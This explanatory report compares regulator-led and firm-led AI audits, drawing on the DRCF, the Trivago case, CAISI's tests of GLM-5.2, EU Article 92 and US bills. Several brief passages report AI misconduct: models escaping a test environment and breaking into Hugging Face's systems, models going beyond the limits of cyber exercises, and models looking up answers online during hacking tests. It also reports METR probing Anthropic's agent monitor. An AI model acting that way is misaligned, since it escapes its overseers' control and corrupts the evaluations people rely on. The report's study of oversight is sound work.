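# Who should audit AI systems: regulators testing models themselves or reviewing the developers' own assessments

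## The three kinds of audit and who can carry them out

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the organisation that runs it, against a stated standard. The standard can be a law, a technical norm or a promise the company has made about its own conduct. Regulators have audited the algorithms of online platforms for some years, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have more recently included outside checks in their rules for the most capable AI models. People disagree about who should do the checking. The regulator could examine the system itself, or it could let the company do so and review its plan and results. A third option is to use independent auditors, whom either the company or the state may choose.

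Audits are meant to narrow the gap between what a developer's staff know about an AI system and what others know. The staff know what data went into training, which internal tests went badly and what they changed before release. A regulator starts with the public product and whatever the company chose to publish. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) observes that directors, senior managers and employees on other projects may also be unable to see whether their colleagues are following the company's safety rules.

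The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) looked at audits as one way to narrow this gap. Four regulators coordinate their work through it: the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and Ofcom, the communications regulator. The DRCF's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper that committed none of the four to a policy, described an auditor as someone with enough specialist knowledge to review a system and explain its effects to people without that knowledge. It also named two other remedies, compulsory disclosure and official approval before a system reaches the market.

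Disclosure has limits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies have good reason to keep many safety details confidential, and that outsiders would need expert help to interpret them anyway. An auditor can read the confidential material and publish a conclusion, but how useful that conclusion is depends on the standard the auditor applies. In 2022 the DRCF found few agreed standards outside heavily regulated sectors such as health and aviation. It warned that an audit without a standard can provide advice but no assurance.

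### Governance, empirical and technical audits

The DRCF sorted audits into three kinds according to what the auditor looks at.

In a governance audit, the auditor checks whether an organisation has suitable policies for its system and has followed them. The auditor relies mostly on documents and records of decisions, and does not test the system. The DRCF's list of methods includes impact assessments (written studies of whom a system may affect and how), compliance audits, and conformity assessments (checks that a product meets legal requirements). The auditor may also study the people who work with the system, for instance how closely a human reviewer checks the system's recommendations before accepting them.

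An empirical audit measures what a system does from its inputs and outputs. An auditor with a direct connection to the system, such as an application programming interface (API, a channel through which one program sends requests to another), can run prepared test cases and compare the results, for example to see whether a facial recognition system makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. An auditor without such a connection can pose as a customer or automatically collect material from public pages. The UK's Advertising Standards Authority created digital avatars to find out whether children were seeing gambling advertisements online. When the European Commission investigated whether Google favoured its own comparison-shopping service, it simulated a different order of search results to see whether clicks changed.

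The best-known empirical audit is probably the news organisation ProPublica's study of COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending among people arrested in the United States. ProPublica compared the predictions with what happened over two years and reported racial bias. The developer denied harmful bias, arguing that it used a different conception of fairness. More measurement could not have settled the dispute, because the two sides had not agreed on a standard of fairness.

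A technical audit looks at how a system works internally. The auditor may read source code, check the quality of training data, interview developers and examine what they set the system to optimise. The auditor may also check built-in controls, such as measures against bias, or use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification.

A single investigation may need all three kinds of audit. The CMA investigated Privacy Sandbox, Google's project to replace third-party cookies in Chrome. Google offered to appoint a monitoring trustee to check its internal processes, including how it kept data separate and recorded design decisions. Google and the CMA also agreed to measure the new technology's effects, for example on publishers' revenues. Functional tests showed whether each component worked as intended.

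Empirical and technical audits overlap. The DRCF classed performance testing as a technical audit, but a tester who gives a model questions and scores the answers uses only its inputs and outputs, as in an empirical audit. Later comparisons depend on the evidence the auditor had, whatever the audit is called.

The DRCF gives the example of a platform that uses an algorithm to moderate hate speech. A governance auditor would read the content policy and compare its definition of hate speech with the legal one. They would then check which posts the algorithm handles on its own, which it flags for a human moderator, and whether human review keeps the risk of error under control. This would show them whether the platform has a sensible procedure, but not how often the algorithm removes lawful posts or misses hate speech.

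An empirical auditor would set up simulated users ("sock puppets"), have them post material already classified as harmful, harmless or ambiguous, and compare the platform's decisions with those the rules require. If the platform removed harmless posts in one dialect far more often than in another, the auditor could measure the difference but could not tell whether the training data, the threshold for removal or the moderators caused it. The results would also not cover any kind of post the auditor had not tested.

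A technical auditor would look for the cause in the training data, the optimisation criteria and the developers' own performance figures, and might find that the training examples contained very little of the dialect. But the auditor would see little of the live service, whose conditions are hard to reproduce in a test, and could not tell from the code whether the platform had chosen the right definition of hate speech. Because empirical audits reveal problems without explaining them, the DRCF suggested that regulators could use them as a first step before a technical audit.

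### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Two auditors can study the same company with the same methods and still answer different questions: whether the firm followed its plan, whether the plan is good enough, or whether the system behaves acceptably.

For a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models), the plan is usually a safety framework, a written account of how the company will assess and limit severe risks such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company followed its framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework and the way the company applies it are enough to deal with the risks. They treat audits of the AI systems themselves as a separate subject.

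The three kinds of audit can easily produce different results for the same company. A company can follow a weak framework exactly, so a clean compliance report does not establish that its model is safe. It can also write an excellent framework and ignore it when a release date approaches. Good test results do not establish that the company keeps its promises, because a model can pass every test even though its developer skipped a step that the framework required.

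Using governance audits to check compliance and empirical audits to check behaviour works only up to a point. If a company promises in its framework that software will monitor its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), the auditor may have to inspect that software to find out whether the company kept its promise. Homewood and colleagues therefore include monitoring systems and codebases among the evidence for a compliance review.

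Existing rules cover different kinds of audit. Under SB 315, a 2026 Illinois law, large frontier developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's requirements, which include publishing a framework. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to having qualified independent evaluators test the model. Both arrangements are fairly new. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks remain limited, partly because no standardised external audits exist.

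### Who might do the work

The firm can audit itself through an internal assurance team or the researchers who test its models. These people have the access and expertise, but they work for a company with an interest in the result.

The firm can also bring in an outsider, such as an accountancy firm, a law firm, a security auditor or a specialist evaluator like METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two recent engagements, both of which depended on the developer's agreement. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked for six days at OpenAI after models there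 escaped a test environment and broke into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved, and they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Alternatively, the state can appoint the auditor. Under British financial law, the FCA can make a company pay for a report by an approved "skilled person" on a matter the FCA specifies, so the company may pay for an auditor it didn't choose. In the EU, *Article 92* of the AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models on its behalf. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission, before appointing an expert, to consider any contracts between that expert and AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

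Finally, the regulator can carry out the audit with its own staff. The Commission may evaluate a model directly, and under the July 2026 regulation it can demand source code, the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity.

An audit is regulator-led if a public authority designs it and either carries it out or has someone else do so. It is firm-led if the developer plans the assessment and runs or commissions it, and the regulator reviews the plan and the results. A "third-party auditor" is anyone who is neither the developer nor the regulator, regardless of who picked them. Some useful auditors fit none of these arrangements. Academics and journalists often test systems on their own initiative, mostly from the outside.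 Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and, as Brundage and colleagues note, found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

### Levels of access

Any auditor's findings depend on what the developer lets them see. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) borrow three terms for types of access from software testing and add a fourth, "outside-the-box" access, for information about how the developer built and deployed the system.

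| Access | What the auditor gets | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Test questions; attempts to provoke harmful answers |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words | Attacks that use those probabilities as a guide |
| White-box | Weights, internal activity and the ability to train the model further | Study of internal mechanisms; searches for dormant capabilities |
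| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, results of internal tests | Review of the developer's methods and data |

Auditors can carry out an empirical audit with black-box access. A governance audit needs documents and perhaps no access to the model, while a technical audit usually needs some combination of internal access and outside-the-box material. Two auditors who both report that they "tested the model" may therefore have done very different things. Casper and colleagues conclude that readers must know what access the auditor had to interpret an audit properly.

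*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates how much access evaluators have to a model, how much information they have about it and how much time they get. According to the paper, outside evaluators often get black-box access, limited information that they cannot always verify, and days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Deeper access would reduce the chance of missing a dangerous capability but increase the risk of leaking trade secrets or security details.

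### Why dominance sharpens the choice

A dominant firm is one with lasting market power, and some laws impose special duties on such firms. The EU calls them "gatekeepers", while the UK's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* uses the term "strategic market status". To designate a firm, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) must find that it has substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity and a position of strategic significance, for example through its size. The assessment of market power must look at least five years ahead. The firm must also have a turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. A designation normally lasts five years.

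In October 2025 the CMA designated Google in general search and search advertising, after finding that more than 90% of UK searches take place on its platform. The decision covers Google's AI-based search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode, but leaves out its Gemini assistant for now. Designation allows the CMA to set rules for how the firm must behave, though it is not a finding of wrongdoing. To check whether the firm follows those rules, the CMA can use section 69, in the Act's *Part 1 Digital Markets*, to order it to perform a test that the CMA has specified. This combines regulator-led and firm-led auditing.

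Frontier developers are a different category. Laws usually define them by computing power and revenue, and a company can meet that definition while facing strong competition. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, counted 47 developers of language models for reasoning, coding and similar tasks in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. It also noted that entry costs are high and that a few of the developers are technology giants. Far fewer than 47 companies are at the frontier.

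Because AI development is concentrated in a few firms, a regulator could plausibly examine each one closely, which it could never do for the thousands of businesses that use algorithms. But those few firms hold most of the relevant information and employ many of the specialists a regulator would want to recruit as inspectors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* says that the leading laboratories understand their technology better than regulators do. The DRCF pointed out that even an auditor with full access will often need the developer's experts to explain how a system works.

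Dominance also weakens the market pressure that the DRCF expected published audit findings to put on companies. Users who learn of a problem can choose another product, but users of a dominant service have fewer alternatives, so more depends on what the regulator does with the findings.

The British regulators have pursued both routes since 2022. Respondents to the discussion paper generally welcomed guidance on third-party audits, though several thought accrediting auditors could be costly, according to the DRCF's summary of 31 submissions. The DRCF also runs a group in which the regulators' technical staff share methods for auditing the AI systems of the firms they regulate (DRCF, 2026).

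The DRCF had already reasoned in its 2022 paper that a regulator gives up some control when it hands part of the monitoring to a third party, and that this is a weaker form of regulation than an audit for which the regulator takes direct responsibility. In exchange, according to the paper, oversight can extend to more systems than the regulator has the capacity to examine itself.

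## The case for the regulator examining the model itself

People who want regulators to test AI models themselves usually start by arguing that a model can harm people who never agreed to the risk. If a model helps someone attack a power grid, for example, households lose electricity and the developer bears only a fraction of the cost. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction, and it is one of the oldest arguments for government intervention. A company deciding how much to spend on testing will tend to consider only its own possible losses.

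The risks of advanced models are also uncertain. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Public vs Private Bodies* that the more demanding tests have no standard method. A garage can check a car's brakes against a fixed limit, so it matters little who owns the garage. An auditor looking for dangerous abilities in a model has to decide what to test, how hard to try and when to stop. Someone who hopes for a good result can be lenient in each of these decisions without recording anything false.

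The evidence from testing may be dangerous. If testers get a model to help with a biological weapon, their notes contain a method for doing it again. Test results could also leak into the data used to train later models, which would spoil the test. Stein and colleagues suggest that a public body may be a more trustworthy keeper of such material than a private firm, and that it can insist on access a company might refuse to anyone else. A developer's own testers also face the same pressure as the rest of the company to cut costs and release products.

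### Who does the auditing in other high-risk industries

Stein and colleagues looked for guidance in nine existing auditing regimes. Eight are American and cover aircraft certification, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings of securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, defence contractors and power grids. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms. For each, they asked who develops the audit's rules and methods, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

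They then scored each industry on seven factors. Four make up what they call "criticality": how badly outsiders could suffer, how uncertain the risks are, how much it costs to verify a firm's claims, and how sensitive the information is. The other three are how concentrated the market is, how scarce auditors' skills are, and how much public attention the risks get.

The researchers scored each factor as low, medium or high, using a rough stand-in for each. For harm to outsiders, they used the British government's National Risk Register. They judged uncertainty by the length of the relevant international standards and the share still in draft. They judged verification costs by how invasive the tests are, and sensitivity by how strictly governments restrict the information. For the remaining factors, they used typical salaries, the number of Google News results and a standard index of market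 concentration.

| Regime | Average score on all factors (1 = low, 3 = high) | Audit tasks the public body takes part in |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, nuclear plants | 2.66 | All three |
| Aviation | 2.43 | All three |
| Medical software | 2.29 | All three |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.00 | All three |
| Cybersecurity, defence contractors | 1.86 | Two |
| Cybersecurity, power grids | 1.86 | Developing rules |
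| Credit ratings | 1.50 | Developing rules |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Developing rules |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Developing rules |

Public bodies did more of the auditing where criticality and market concentration were high. The researchers explain the link with criticality by the need for independence, since a government is less willing to depend on an auditor with a stake in the result when more can go wrong and checking is harder. Concentration matters because an agency can keep up with a handful of reactor operators, but there are too many kinds of radio device for it to test each one.

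Stein and colleagues describe who conducts audits but do not measure whether the audits work. They instead assume that a regime is effective when the type of auditor suits the conditions of the industry, an idea from the economics of hybrid organisations. The table would look the same if public agencies had taken over nuclear audits for purely political reasons and done them badly. The researchers acknowledge that politics and history also shaped these regimes.

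The scores are also fragile. They cover only nine cases, and the researchers concede that their cut-offs between low, medium and high are somewhat arbitrary. In the appendix, they rate information about radio devices as highly sensitive because of export controls, but in the main text they cite its lower sensitivity as a reason for leaving those audits to private firms.

From the comparison they derive a three-step procedure for deciding who should carry out an audit:

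1. **Criticality.** If the risks are severe or uncertain, the information sensitive or the claims costly to verify, the audit should go to a public body or to auditors that a public body appoints. Firms should choose their own auditors only where people understand the risks well and the test is standardised.
2. **Efficiency.** The next thing to ask is who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them most cheaply. A large number of audits that need no sensitive information favours private firms.
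3. **Suitable auditors.** The answers show whether independence or flexible capacity matters more, and the government picks the type of auditor that offers it.

When applied to AI, the procedure leads to a fairly narrow role for public bodies. Stein and colleagues want them directly involved in grey-box and white-box tests for critical risks, such as threats to national security, where the auditor sees sensitive information. The testing team might combine officials, outside experts appointed by the government and senior staff from the developer. Private auditors under public supervision could handle governance audits, most security audits and standardised black-box tests. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that even this role would require hundreds of public auditors in a jurisdiction the size of the United States.

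The recommendation also depends on how much harm to expect from advanced AI, which the researchers did not know. Largely for that reason, the study's average score for advanced AI ranges from 1.7, below the power grid, to 2.86, above nuclear plants. Someone who thinks the risks of AI are modest could follow the same three steps and recommend private auditors.

### Taking apart Trivago's ranking algorithm

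An Australian case shows what a regulator can learn by examining a system, and how long it can take to act on the result. Trivago, a website that compares hotel prices from booking sites, displayed one offer for each hotel in large green type. In television advertisements, it promised to help people find "the ideal hotel for the best price". Booking sites paid Trivago a fee for each click on their offers. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) suspected that this fee, more than the room price, determined which offer got the prominent position.

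The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020) describes the examination. The ACCC's computer science expert worked from source code, written descriptions of the algorithm, and data from Trivago for three dates and four cities. The algorithm scored every offer and selected the one with the highest score. The expert did not at first have the weights Trivago gave each input, so he reconstructed them. He found that price had the largest influence on the score.

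An input can strongly affect the scores without having much effect on which offer wins. Most of the expensive offers never had a chance, so price could explain their low scores without explaining which of the leading offers won. The expert therefore trained a second model to predict which offer would win and measured how much each input contributed to the prediction. The booking site's fee contributed between 52.9% and 59.2%, and the price contributed at most 1%.

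Trivago's expert, who had the real weights, strongly disagreed with this method. He changed the inputs and observed whether a different offer won. By his measure, price was the most important factor, at 45.5% to 60%, followed by the fee, at 33.8% to 44.8%. He argued that the algorithm penalised high prices so heavily that all the offers with a serious chance of winning had similar prices, so the fee decided between them. He compared this to a neighbourhood where every flat costs about the same to rent. Rent would seem irrelevant to which flats find tenants, although no one would visit a flat that cost much more.

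The experts agreed that, in 66.8% of listings, Trivago gave the top position to an offer that was not the cheapest. The difference was often small, with the top offer within 1% of the cheapest in 63.1% of listings and more than 10% above it in about 12%. But when a more expensive offer ranked above the cheapest one, the fee explained the choice better than any other factor.

The judge did not have to choose between the two methods, which he thought answered different questions. The fee was a very significant factor even by the measure Trivago's own expert used. The judge found that Trivago had misled consumers and breached several sections of Australian consumer law.

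A minor point in the judgment bears on who should audit. Trivago had told the ACCC that part of its algorithm adjusted for the quality of each booking site's web page. Neither expert could examine how the company calculated this adjustment, and Trivago called no employee to explain it. The judge declined to accept that it worked as described. A regulator that only reviewed the company's written account would have had to trust the claim or ask for more documents. *The Deceptive Algorithm in Court*, a legal commentary from SCL, concludes that a short description of an algorithm will not convince a judge.

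In April 2022 the court ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million. According to the ACCC's *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers*, the company admitted receiving about A$58 million in fees from clicks on offers that were not the cheapest. RNZ (2022) reported that the court estimated consumers had overpaid by about A$30 million.

The Trivago case was slow, as critics often say regulator-led audits are, but the technical work took up little of the time. The conduct began in December 2016, and the ACCC went to court in August 2018 (ACCC, *Trivago loses appeal after misleading consumers over hotel ads*). The ACCC's expert delivered his first report in May 2019, and by early September the two experts had exchanged replies and written a joint report. The penalty came more than five years after the conduct started, and by then Trivago had redesigned its website several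 times. A regulator that could test an algorithm without first preparing a lawsuit might have found the problem much sooner.

In *Algorithmic Collusion and Scrutiny*, Feiglin (2020) proposed a legal power for regulators to connect to a company's algorithm and run experiments on it before any particular complaint. Feiglin, who worked at the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) but wrote in a personal capacity, thought regulators could not otherwise understand how opaque systems harm consumers. The ACCC had no specific power to run such experiments. It could demand documents and information, and its chairman hoped to learn about Google's and Facebook's algorithms by "throwing a lot of things" at them from outside.

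### Testing a frontier model

Trivago's algorithm had about a dozen inputs, and two experts could work out what each input did. Nobody can do the same with the billions of weights in a large language model, so government testers mostly give the model tasks and measure how it performs.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, ran its own tests on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai had published the model's weights on 16 June 2026, so CAISI needed no permission. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers with the settings Z.ai recommended. To check that it had set the model up properly, it first reproduced two of Z.ai's published results.

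CAISI then compared GLM-5.2 with American models on public tests and on private tests it had written. Developers can inflate a model's score on a public test by training the model on the questions, deliberately or by accident. The table gives each model's score as a percentage.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software faults (public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
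| Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine (public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles (public) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was within six points of GPT-5.5 on the public software test but 36 points behind on the private one. The tests measure different skills, so the gap doesn't prove that Z.ai trained on the public questions, but it does make the company's own claims look generous. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, whereas CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test.

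CAISI also tested behavior on which the developer had published no results. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working software attack. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. However, none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it when it worked as an agent handling emails, calendars and documents.

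CAISI had the full weights of GLM-5.2 but ran the model without studying its internal workings, so its audit was empirical rather than technical. It also left in place the refusals that Z.ai had trained into the model, although it warned that anyone running the model can remove them. People could therefore misuse the model at least as easily as the results indicate.

Testing closed models requires more cooperation from developers. To score the American models' abilities, CAISI used versions that are unavailable to the public, with some of the outer safeguards switched off. An office that relies on voluntary agreements can test such versions only while the companies supply them, which is one of the main reasons supporters want compulsory testing.

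Running the test also gives the examiner the full record of what the model did, which a summary of scores leaves out. When CAISI read the transcripts of an earlier set of 40 hacking exercises, it found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked up a solution online in three cases and the company's o3 had done so in one. A tester who counted only correct answers would have recorded all four as successes.

Tests run by governments can also be unsafe. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran cyber tests with internet access and with the developers' protective filters turned off, and the models went beyond the limits of the exercise. The institute told CyberScoop that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled this, but that it had not expected behaviour so severe.

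### When a test looks like approval

A government test can also mislead people who treat it as approval. A company could truthfully advertise that an official agency had failed to hijack its model with 31 known attacks. But CAISI's report also found that GLM-5.2 gave way sooner than the closed American models to attacks that CAISI's software had developed for the purpose. Both findings apply only to the version and settings that CAISI used, and CAISI cautioned that the model might behave differently on Z.ai's own service.

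Careful publication reduces this danger. CAISI described its tests, gave margins of error and qualified its main conclusions with "probably". The US road safety agency also tests in public. It crashes cars into walls, shares the data and sets standards, according to a November 2026 Associated Press article about CAISI.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) also describes how easily publication can stop. CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Two former officials said anonymously that the White House had recently asked the office to report to it informally. The office had no permanent leader after one director lost the job within days and the next resigned within months.

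Critics feared that the government might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the office more attention and money. Either way, an assessment that nobody outside government can read does little for the public. By September, the White House had also not released the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that it settled in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

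Public auditors don't depend on the developer for fees, but they do depend on politicians for budgets and appointments, which weakens the claim that they are independent. Stein and colleagues list politicisation, corruption and the hope of a later job with a developer among the things that can compromise them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues against accepting important claims about AI on "institutional faith" without verifiable evidence, and the same standard can reasonably apply to a government laboratory's claims.

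### The EU's power to evaluate models

European Union law lets the regulator examine models directly. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce the AI Act against their developers. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

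Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate a model in two situations, according to the text published by the European Commission. The Office may check whether a developer is complying with the Act if the documents and information it has already requested are not enough. It may also investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Office must therefore try document review before testing a model for ordinary compliance, but not before investigating these risks.

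The Commission has tried to make its right of access usable in practice. The implementing regulation requires it to specify how and by when a developer must provide access, and allows it to set minimum speeds and volumes for the connection. Without such minimums, a developer could technically comply by offering a connection too slow for evaluators to finish their work. The rules took effect on 10 August.

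These powers concentrate authority in one office, which can investigate a company, judge the evidence and impose the penalty. Procedural safeguards partly address this concern. The AI Office must consult a board of member states' representatives before it evaluates a model. The implementing regulation also sets rules on a company's right to see the file and respond to preliminary findings, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. These steps protect developers from arbitrary treatment, but each takes time.

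The Office has started cautiously. On 24 August it sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems that summer, a Commission spokesman told developers on 11 September to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic and could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, as quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) still described such incidents as the first test of the rules. By early December the Office had apparently not announced a formal evaluation under Article 92.

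It is therefore too early to judge whether the power works, and the Office has only 36 people in its evaluation unit, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Hugging Face incident also showed that the right to examine a model is of little use if the regulator doesn't know when to examine it, a problem that more staff may not solve. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

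### Proposals for compulsory testing in the United States

In 2025 US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would go further than the EU's rules by requiring every developer of a sufficiently large model to take part in a government testing programme before releasing the model. The details below come from Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

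The bill covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The Department of Energy, which already runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, would have 90 days to set up the programme. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. The department's testers would attack each model with methods at least as strong as they expected real adversaries to use, and would look for signs of scheming, loss of control and usefulness as a weapon. Where feasible, the department would also arrange assessments by independent third parties. A developer that stayed out of the programme or released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

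Blumenthal defended the bill by arguing that companies had rushed unsafe products to market, often without basic testing. Hawley wanted Congress and the public to have better information about the risks. Both arguments rest on the developers' conflict of interest, and both hold even if the department is no better at testing than the companies, as long as it has the same access and no product to sell.

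Delay is a more serious objection here than in the Trivago case, because a company could not sell its model until it had complied. A slow department would hold up harmless products along with dangerous ones. Even a thorough test before release would not catch everything. Daniel Ho of Stanford University called testing before deployment important but "not enough", and urged lawmakers to add a system for reporting harm afterwards. Dangerous models could also fall below the threshold, since better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing power.

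The penalty is for refusing to take part or releasing a model without complying, which is different from requiring every model to pass a fixed safety test. But if the department tested a model and the company then released it, many people would probably assume the government had found it safe.

The problem of political pressure is also most acute under this bill. An administration that controlled when models were released could favour friendly companies or pressure a developer that had criticised it, without openly rejecting any model. The department would hold copies of the industry's most valuable secrets, and the bill requires it to develop options for government control, "including potential nationalization", in case tests suggest that artificial superintelligence is likely to arise.

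Hawley and Blumenthal included some limits. Only Congress could approve a change to the computing threshold, the department would have to report to Congress every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. These measures give lawmakers some control over the programme as a whole, but they offer less help to a company that suspects someone is delaying its test on purpose.

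Like the bill, a later letter to Congress reflected distrust of developers, but it did not ask the government to do all the testing. On 16 September 2026, after the summer's incidents, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate to demand that the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they wrote that voluntary promises of openness "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

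The signatories asked that audits be "both mandatory and conducted independently". Either a government laboratory or a private auditor with no ties to the developer could conduct such audits. If private auditors did some of the testing, no single agency would both write the rules and run every test, but the government would have to make sure that those auditors were independent.

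## The case for reviewing the firm's own assessment plans

A developer can test a model from the first weeks of training, long before anyone outside the company has heard of it. Its staff already know the system well, and they can replace a test within days if it stops being informative. An agency that had written the same test into a regulation would have to consult the public and publish an amendment. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that disclosure rules are the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The regulator can also oversee more models if it reads plans and results instead of building every test itself.

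The developer still has a conflict of interest, so supporters of this approach want the law to require the company to write down how it will find and limit severe risks, show the plan to outsiders and pay a penalty if it breaks its own rules.

### The theory of management-based regulation

This way of regulating is much older than frontier AI. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, compared it with two more familiar kinds of rule. A government worried about contaminated meat can tell processors which equipment to use (technology-based regulation), limit the bacteria in the finished product (performance-based regulation), or require each plant to work out where contamination might occur and write a plan to prevent it. They called the third approach management-based regulation because the government intervenes when the firm is planning.

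Each approach suits different conditions. A limit on bacteria works if the government can measure them cheaply and in time. An equipment rule works if most plants operate alike and their technology stays stable. Management-based regulation is most justified when neither is true, because firms then know far more than the government about how to prevent harm.

Frontier AI fits this description fairly well. Legislators worry most about catastrophes that have not happened yet, so they cannot count them and set a limit. Training methods also change too quickly for a fixed list of safeguards. One practical argument, that there are far too many sites for officials to examine closely, applies less well to AI. The American rule on chemical accidents that Coglianese and Lazer studied covered more than 25,000 facilities, but there are few enough frontier developers for a regulator to read every plan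 carefully and perhaps approve it in advance.

Under the conditions so far, a firm could make a better plan than the government, but it may not. To explain when it will, Coglianese and Lazer modelled the firm's decision in two stages. Planning costs the firm C, and carrying out the plan brings it a net gain M, which can be negative. The firm learns M only by planning, so beforehand it has to rely on the expected value, E(M). The government can change the decision with two expected penalties, P1 for not planning and P2 for planning without following through. Each depends on the size of the fine and the chance that the government detects the violation.

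| Does planning pay for the firm? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the government must require |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, E(M) − C > 0 | Yes, M > 0 | Nothing |
| No, E(M) − C < 0 | Yes, M > 0 | Planning |
| Yes, E(M) − C > 0 | No, M < 0 | Carrying out the plan, with enough openness that the firm cannot hide what it found |
| No, E(M) − C < 0 | No, M < 0 | Both planning and carrying out the plan |

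Coglianese and Lazer thought the situation in the last row was probably the most common. It is also the hardest for the regulator, which has to judge how good the firm's planning is and then check what the firm did.

They also used an example to show how regulation can discourage a firm from planning. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million. Its expected gain from planning, E(M), is then $100,000, and it will plan if doing so costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that planning will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, on which the regulator would make the firm spend $2 million. E(M) falls to minus $100,000, and the firm would rather not plan. An AI developer is in a similar position if a bad result on a test for dangerous abilities would oblige it to add expensive safeguards. A law that punished companies for breaking their promises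 but didn't require them to test could therefore discourage testing.

The evidence from food safety is mixed. In 1997 and 1998 the United States began requiring processors of meat, poultry and fish to identify hazards at each stage of production, set a limit for each critical point and record whether they stayed within it. When the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and 42 of those had incomplete hazard analyses. The Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors only once a year. In about half of its inspections, the production line it had chosen wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork.

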